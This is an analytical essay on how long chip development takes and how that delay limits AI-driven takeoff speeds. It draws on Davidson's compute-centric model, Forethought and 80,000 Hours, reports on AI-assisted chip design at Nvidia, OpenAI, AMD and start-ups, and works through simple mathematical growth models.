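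*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presented a more detailed model two years before the Forethought work. It defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The model simulates how quickly developers increase "effective compute", which is software quality times computing power per dollar times the dollars spent on the largest training run. As AI automates more research, software and hardware improve faster. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

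The model includes a delay between a chip's design and its commercial release. The best guess is one year, an average over improvements that need new factories and those that don't. The cautious value is two and a half years, roughly the time needed to build a factory. The aggressive value is zero, for designs that existing production lines can make almost immediately. After the delay, factories still need months or years to make enough of the new chips to matter worldwide.

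The one-year delay is close to Rubin's 13 months from tape-out, but like Forethought's remark, it starts from a finished design. For the roughly three years before tape-out, the model lets more research gradually produce better hardware. In an actual program, engineers who have an idea after the architecture is settled usually have to save it for a later chip. The model therefore probably makes hardware respond too quickly early in a takeoff, when people still do much of the design work. It should be more accurate later if AI has made that work very fast.

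In a three-year takeoff, a one-year delay also means that chip improvements made in the final year come too late to contribute. Those made in the second year reach the market only during the third, and factories then need time to increase production.

Davidson acknowledged that the model leaves out other delays, including the time between developing an AI system and deploying it. He adjusted the results by eye for these delays and for the possibility of sudden jumps in ability. The median stayed at about three years, but the middle 80% widened to between 0.3 and 20 years.

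### Faster software on existing chips

People who expect a very fast takeoff can accept all of these delays, because many of them don't expect new chips to drive it. If AI improves its own algorithms, developers can run the result on the chips they already have. Each round of improvement takes about as long as training a model, though improvements made after the main training run can take days. Davidson expected superintelligence to arrive less than a year after AI matched human professionals at almost all cognitive tasks, mainly because of software improvements.

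80,000 Hours contrasts two groups of forecasters. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven mainly by algorithms, with chips and robots becoming important afterwards. An example is AI 2027, a scenario of what would happen if AI could automate coding in 2027. The other group expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, as in the GATE model from the research group Epoch AI.

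Hardware delay matters much more to the second group's prediction than to the first's. If a company taped out a chip on the first day of a 12-month software explosion and took as long as Nvidia did with Rubin to begin volume shipments, the chip would ship a month after the explosion ended. A company could complete the hardware loop several times in the second group's 5 to 20 years, so cutting the loop from four years to one would greatly change that prediction.

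Software could also contribute much more than chips in a single year. According to 80,000 Hours, better algorithms have each year more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely fit three years of progress into one. Tripling three times would multiply the number of models by about 27, turning 10 million digital workers into 270 million. A year of growth in chip production would double the total.

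The extra chips would be just as useful for running the new software, even though engineers would have begun designing most of them three or four years earlier, without knowing when the software explosion would come. The explosion needs a steady supply of chips, so the release interval and the number of chips made matter more than the development time.

This reply is weakest in assuming that software can keep improving quickly enough without more computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite estimates of r for software that range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for problem solvers, with 1.4 for training image-recognition models. An overall estimate that also counts gains in ability is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Acceleration requires r to stay above 1, so they give it only about an even chance.

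The need for experiments is one reason it might fall short. A company with a hundred times as many AI researchers would not have a hundred times as many chips to test their ideas on, and running the researchers would take up some of those chips. Davidson and colleagues cite a range of 0.5 to 2 for r after allowing for this. If experiments are the main limit, software progress would depend on the supply of new chips.

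The 2026 chips support the claim that hardware is slower to respond. Nvidia and OpenAI have used AI to speed up design work, but both still had to allow about a year after tape-out. In that time, an AI company could train four models one after another if each took three months.

These cases don't show whether each model would help researchers build the next one sooner. 80,000 Hours estimated that AI made AI researchers perhaps 3% to 30% more productive. That estimate predates the models of late 2026 and is probably too low now. But even a much larger productivity gain could fade if the remaining improvements became harder to find.

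Forethought thinks a software explosion might improve efficiency about a thousandfold and then slow down. AI companies would then need better chips, or more of them, to continue at the same pace, and the hardware delay would matter again. If the explosion had lasted less than a year, the first new chips to arrive afterwards would be ones that had taped out before it began.

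## What happens to a pipeline when AI speeds up design

The two simple models below illustrate how much the hardware delay slows the feedback loop. They leave out nearly everything about real chips except development time, so their results are not forecasts.

### Growth from one chip to the next

Suppose a company designs every new chip with the help of AI running on its best existing chips, and each new chip is g times better than the ones in use when its program began. If development takes L years, performance rises by a factor of g every L years, and the growth rate per year is

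ln(g) / L

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing 0.69, the logarithm of 2, by this rate gives the time performance takes to double. The release interval, C, does not appear in the formula.

With g = 4 and L = 4 years, growth is 0.35 a year and performance doubles every two years. The table shows the performance of the best chip on sale relative to the year 0 chip.

| Year | Four-year programs, yearly launches | Four-year programs, half-yearly launches | Two-year programs, yearly launches |
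|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 1.2 | |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | | 1.7 | |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.5 | | 2.4 | |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3.5 | | 3.4 | |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With yearly launches, the year 0 chip helps design the year 4 chip, the year 1 chip helps design the year 5 chip, and so on, so the company has four chains of chips. Launching twice as often gives it eight chains, but each still takes four years to produce its next chip. Customers see twice as many launches, each with a gain of 19% instead of 41%. By contrast, halving the development time makes performance double every year.

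The formula assumes that better chips don't shorten development and that a new program starts on the day a chip ships. The second assumption holds when L is a whole number of release intervals. Otherwise, the newest chips are some months old when the next program starts, and the loop time (the time for one full pass round the feedback loop) exceeds L by that many months.

It also assumes that g stays the same, which can't last forever. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm and about a millionfold in total before it reaches physical limits. At g = 4 and with four-year programs, a hundredfold improvement takes a little over three passes, or 13 years, and a millionfold improvement takes ten passes, or 40 years.

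### A delay in continuous progress

In the second model, improvements arrive continuously instead of one chip at a time. Let x(t) be the performance of the chips on sale at time t. Then

x′(t) = r x(t − L)

The left side is the speed at which performance is improving now. The right side depends on performance L years ago, because AI running on the chips of that time did the research that is reaching the market today. The rate r says how much improvement per year a given amount of computing power produces. (It is not the r that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use for returns to research. In their terms, this model describes the borderline case, in which doubling the total research doubles performance once.)

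Without a delay, performance would grow at the rate r. To find the growth with a delay, suppose it has settled at a steady rate s. Performance L years ago was then lower by a factor of e^(sL), so

s = r e^(−sL)

Multiplying both sides by L e^(sL) gives

sL e^(sL) = rL

The Lambert function, W, solves equations of this form. W(z) is the number w for which w e^w = z. So sL = W(rL), and the growth rate is

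s = W(rL) / L

For example, with L = 4 and r = 0.35, rL is 1.4. W(1.4) is about 0.70, because 0.70 × e^0.70 is about 1.4. Dividing 0.70 by 4 gives growth of about 0.17 a year.

| Delay | Growth per year, r = 0.35 | Doubling time | Growth per year, r = 3.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 2 years | 3.5 | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 4 years | 0.17 | 4 years | 0.49 | 17 months |

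With a four-year delay, making research ten times as productive, from r = 0.35 to r = 3.5, less than triples growth. Another tenfold increase, to r = 35, would raise growth only from 0.49 to 0.91, because W rises slowly when its input is large. The delay also reduces growth by a larger factor as research gets faster: removing it would double growth at r = 0.35 but multiply it by seven at r = 3.5. So a delay that hardly mattered when people did the research could become the main limit on growth once AI does it.

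The two models give different results for shorter programs. Halving the program length L doubles growth in the first model, but in the second, halving it from four years to two at r = 0.35 raises growth only from 0.17 to 0.22. This is because a two-year program achieves as much as a four-year one in the first model but has half as long to make progress in the second. The first model is the better guide if AI does the same design work in less time, and the second is better if a company ships sooner with less work done.

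An AI that speeds up research may well shorten programs too. In the second model, raising r from 0.35 to 3.5 while cutting L from four years to one multiplies growth by more than six. Raising r alone multiplies it by 2.8, and cutting L alone by 1.5.

### A tenfold speed-up partway through

Both formulas give steady rates of growth. They don't show what happens in the months after AI suddenly gets better at design, when a company already has several programs under way.

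Suppose a company starts a program every 12 months, and each takes 36 months to reach tape-out and another 12 to finish. At month 0, AI makes all the work before tape-out ten times faster but doesn't change the later stages. At that point, one chip has just taped out, two are still in design, and one program is just starting.

| Program | Design work left, at the old pace | Tape-out | Launch | Launch without the speed-up | Months from definition to launch |
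|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | None | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 12 | 48 |
| Second | 12 months | Month 1.2 | Month 13.2 | Month 24 | 37.2 |
| Third | 24 months | Month 2.4 | Month 14.4 | Month 36 | 26.4 |
| New | 36 months | Month 3.6 | Month 15.6 | Month 48 | 15.6 |

Customers see no change for the first year after AI speeds up design. Then the company launches four chips in under four months, 1.2 months apart. A new program now takes 15.6 months, about a third of the old 48, though someone who saw only the launches might think development had become ten times faster. Even if design took no time, each program would still need the 12 months after tape-out. The company had also defined three of the four chips before the speed-up, so only the last one to launch was designed with AI from the beginning.

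If the company keeps starting one program a year, the burst ends there, and the next two chips ship in months 27.6 and 39.6. To keep launching every 1.2 months, it would have to start programs at the same rate. By Little's law, it would then have 15.6 / 1.2, or 13, programs in progress, with three in design, as before, and ten between tape-out and launch, up from one. It would need ten sets of masks a year, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars on an advanced node.

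It would also have less time to learn from each chip. First silicon takes eight to twelve weeks to come back. By then the second chip will have taped out and the third may have too, so a shared flaw could be in three sets of masks before anyone finds it. A cautious company might delay the later chips until it had tested the first, or cancel some of them.

In the first model, with g = 4 and a program starting every 1.2 months, the chip that ships in month 15.6 can help with a program that starts the same day. The hardware loop then takes 15.6 months, so performance quadruples in that time and doubles every 7.8 months instead of every 24. If the company still starts only one program a year, the chip can't help until the next program starts in month 24. The loop then takes 24 months, and performance doubles every 12. The release interval made no difference when development took four years, but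 it matters once it is almost as long as the development time.

Under the old schedule, each yearly launch was 41% better than the last. Someone who mistook the release interval for the loop time would expect the same gain every 1.2 months. Performance would then double every 2.4 months, more than three times as fast as the loop allows.

### Faster tasks and shorter programs

No company has reported speeding up all of its design work tenfold, but several have reported larger gains on single tasks. Nvidia, for example, reports redrawing its standard cells overnight. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains how its system, NVCell, does this for 2,500 to 3,000 cells. One program proposes layouts, and a second corrects the places where they break the factory's design rules. The second program learns by trial and error, receiving a reward for each violation it removes and a small penalty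 for each step it takes.

Nvidia's NVCell tool saves eight engineers about ten months' work each, but it shortens a chip's development by ten months only if everyone else would otherwise have been waiting for the cells it lays out. The others usually have architecture and logic to work on in the meantime, so the project probably finishes much less than ten months sooner. Nvidia first described NVCell in 2021 and must have used such tools, to some extent, through much of the development of its recent chips, yet those chips still seem to have taken three to four years to develop. William Dally's research team at Nvidia is now trying to use AI to shorten verification as well.

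Other tools improve the chip more than the schedule. Nvidia's PrefixRL, which also learns by trial and error, designs arithmetic circuits. Its 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than one from standard design tools. Dally called the circuits "bizarre" and said they were 20 to 30% better than human designs. In the first model, a better circuit raises g but doesn't change L.

The best evidence of a shorter program is OpenAI's Jalapeño, because working chips exist. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* says an advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months to develop, and often longer. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work.) OpenAI took nine months, which is half that or less. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, also reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. But the usual figure includes architecture work, so OpenAI's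 16 months from first hiring to tape-out may be a fairer comparison, and that is only two to eight months shorter than usual.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. In its June announcement, OpenAI said its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", and also credited Broadcom's expertise and close work between hardware and software teams. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) discusses an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that engineers gave the models components they had already optimized, and the models searched for better combinations of settings. He said this made the components considerably smaller and saved weeks.

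By August OpenAI was giving AI more credit, saying it had made the nine-month schedule possible by helping the team explore designs and by shortening the rounds of design, measurement and verification. Both accounts may be true, since Brockman was describing one use of AI and the team had others. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Nobody has run the same program without AI, and the only saving anyone has tied to a particular task is measured in weeks.

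Some of the gains are in the chip itself. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI said AI had cut the area of the chip's matrix engine, which does most of a model's arithmetic, by 10% and the area of another set of arithmetic circuits by 8%.

AMD has reported larger savings, though for a chip it hasn't released. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, writes that a year's worth of chip development allegedly took under five months. PPA stands for power, performance and area, which designers trade off against one another. OpenAI says it is using the same approach with AMD that it used on Jalapeño's circuits, which suggests that the gains come from improving parts of an existing design.

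AMD's two figures are comparable in the first model if 14% better PPA counts as 14% more performance. Gaining 14% in every generation would raise g from 4 to 4.56 and growth from 0.35 to 0.38 a year. Taking seven months off a four-year program would raise growth to 0.41. The time saved would therefore raise growth more than the better design, provided that AMD can launch seven months earlier. If another part of the chip was holding up the schedule, doing a year's work in five months would not change L.

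### Designs from start-ups

Start-ups and toolmakers claim much more. In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator. The company said its AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, reports that the AI wrote all the logic, tests, firmware and drivers, and that the tests covered more than 95% of the code in every block.

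Redwood runs real language models, but on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Architect Labs projects from measurements on the FPGA that a version made on Samsung's 8 nm process would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and use a little over half the power. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, writes that the project "remains a prototype and a projection". Running on an FPGA shows that the logic works, but it doesn't test a layout for the 8 nm process, the yield or the chip's behaviour when hot.

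Another start-up, Verkor, gave its AI system a 219-word specification and got back a complete processor design running at 1.48 GHz. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011, and Verkor tested it in simulation without having it made. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven hardware research, cites a second Verkor paper, by Krishna, Krishna and Chin, which states in its title that an agent built an inference accelerator in 80 hours.

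Toolmakers also promise large time savings on ordinary projects. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports a start-up's claim to cut design time from months to days, and Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time* cites a reduction of up to tenfold. Both companies sell the tools, and "up to" can describe the best result on a single task.

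The start-ups' chips are small, but they show that AI can take a simple chip from specification to tested logic in days, and AI has improved quickly at other kinds of engineering. A leading GPU is harder to design because it has far more circuits, has to work with several other new chips and has to reach high speeds on a manufacturing process that may also be new. If AI could design one in two weeks, the time before tape-out would almost disappear, but the company would still have to wait for the factory to make it.

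### Shorter physical stages

One could object that all these calculations treat the time after tape-out as fixed. Chen expects development cycles to shrink to perhaps a third of their present length, even if spending on research stays roughly flat. In the sudden-change example, the tenfold speed-up before tape-out cut development time from 48 months to 15.6, almost exactly a third. AI would have to shorten the stages after tape-out as well to reduce it much further.

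At that point, another tenfold speed-up in design would save only about three months. Halving the time after tape-out would save six months and shorten development to 9.6 months, so with g = 4 performance would double every 4.8 months. The objection therefore changes the value of L in the models but not the formulas.

AI can shorten some of this time without any change in the factory. Better verification might let a company put its first silicon into production, saving a second trip through the factory of two to four months. AI can also write software for new chips. OpenAI says it used AI to get three outside models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although they had not been part of the production plan. On some parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts.

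Jalapeño has not reached customers quickly, despite the quick software work. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had been testing actual chips for only three months by late August 2026, so the first ones arrived about six months after tape-out. Production will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output due at the end of the year. OpenAI will therefore make most of the planned supply about two years after tape-out and more than three years after the first hiring.

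Part of that time may reflect demand, prices or memory supply rather than a technical limit, so it isn't a lower bound. Rubin took less time. Shan and colleagues date its tape-out to October 2025, counting the complete package of chips and memory, which would make the wait for volume shipments about 11 months instead of 13.

Chips for cars can take longer. EVMagz reports that analysts estimate manufacture, validation and qualification take 12 to 24 months or more after the design is final. If design takes 36 months and the steps after tape-out take 24, making design ten times faster would cut total development time by a little over half, from 60 months to 27.6.

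Forethought expects companies to try to shorten these delays, for instance by finding faster ways to build chip factories, but gives reasons why this would happen late. Hardware research needs physical experiments, so an AI can't check its ideas as quickly as it can in software. Specialists also pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves little for an AI to train on. AI might overcome both problems, but this would affect the hardware loop only once the new methods were working in factories.

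### Changes to chips already in development

In the first model, AI can improve a chip using only the computers available when the chip's development program began. In practice, engineers can use better AI as soon as they get it, and they can add features late in development, as Intel did with Haswell.

Fast design also makes late changes much quicker. In the sudden-change example, the second program has done 24 months of design work when the new AI arrives. The company could finish that design and launch it in month 13.2, or start again with current ideas and launch in month 15.6. Starting again delays the launch by 2.4 months, compared with two years under the old schedule. The oldest chip is different, because it has already taped out and any change to its circuits would need new masks.

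Architect Labs makes a similar claim for Redwood. According to 凤凰网, the company's system can rebuild and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change in the specification. The 48 hours don't include tests of the whole chip, which depend on how fast the standard design tools run. If this works for larger chips, architects could wait until shortly before tape-out to decide what a chip should do.

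Late changes can make a chip considerably better before its next generation arrives. B0, the second version of OpenAI's first-generation Jalapeño chip, was already in the factory in August 2026, about three months after the first chips came back. Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt. They think OpenAI probably used what it learned from the first version to improve B0's tools for tracing what the chip is doing. Most of the other changes may have been planned earlier.

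The second model can include late changes as a second, shorter delay. Suppose a quarter of all improvement reaches the market after one year and the rest after four. The equation becomes

x′(t) = 0.75 r x(t − 4) + 0.25 r x(t − 1)

At r = 0.35, growth rises from 0.17 to 0.19 a year. At r = 3.5, it rises from 0.49 to 0.65, an increase of about a third. Late changes therefore matter more as research speeds up, so a company with very fast AI would have good reason to keep as much of a chip open to change as it could.

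Software updates take effect even sooner, because they improve chips customers already own. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. Gains that large are common only while the software is new, and they run out unless new chips arrive.

### More programs at once

A company could also use faster design to run more programs and try more ideas. The best of eight chips should be better than the best of four. Running more programs would then affect growth after all, by raising g.

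Making each chip a larger improvement speeds up growth, but the effect is small compared with that of a shorter development time. In the first model, growth depends on the logarithm of g, which is how many times better each chip is than the ones its designers used. With four-year programs, doubling growth would require a g of 16 instead of 4.

Trying more designs is unlikely to achieve that. Suppose competing designs for the same chip vary in performance with a standard deviation of about 20%. On average, the better of two would beat a typical design by 11%, and the best of eight by 30%. Choosing the best of eight in every generation would raise g from 4 to about 5.2 and growth from 0.35 to 0.41 a year. That is 19% faster growth for eight times the design work, whereas halving development time would double growth.

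AI could make the extra designs cheap, and a company can compare them in simulation and manufacture only the best. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño predicts performance to within 5% of measured values, so engineers could use it to identify a design that is 30% better, but not reliably one that is 3% better. Simulations of new designs can be less accurate, as Apple reportedly found with the A16's graphics.

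The gain would be larger if designs varied more, or if one program discovered something that every other program could use. AMD's leapfrogging teams pass ideas along in this way. Engineers can immediately apply an idea from the design stage to any chip that hasn't taped out, which in the second model would be a late change with a short delay. If they can learn something only from finished silicon, they have to wait for the factory, however many programs the company is running.
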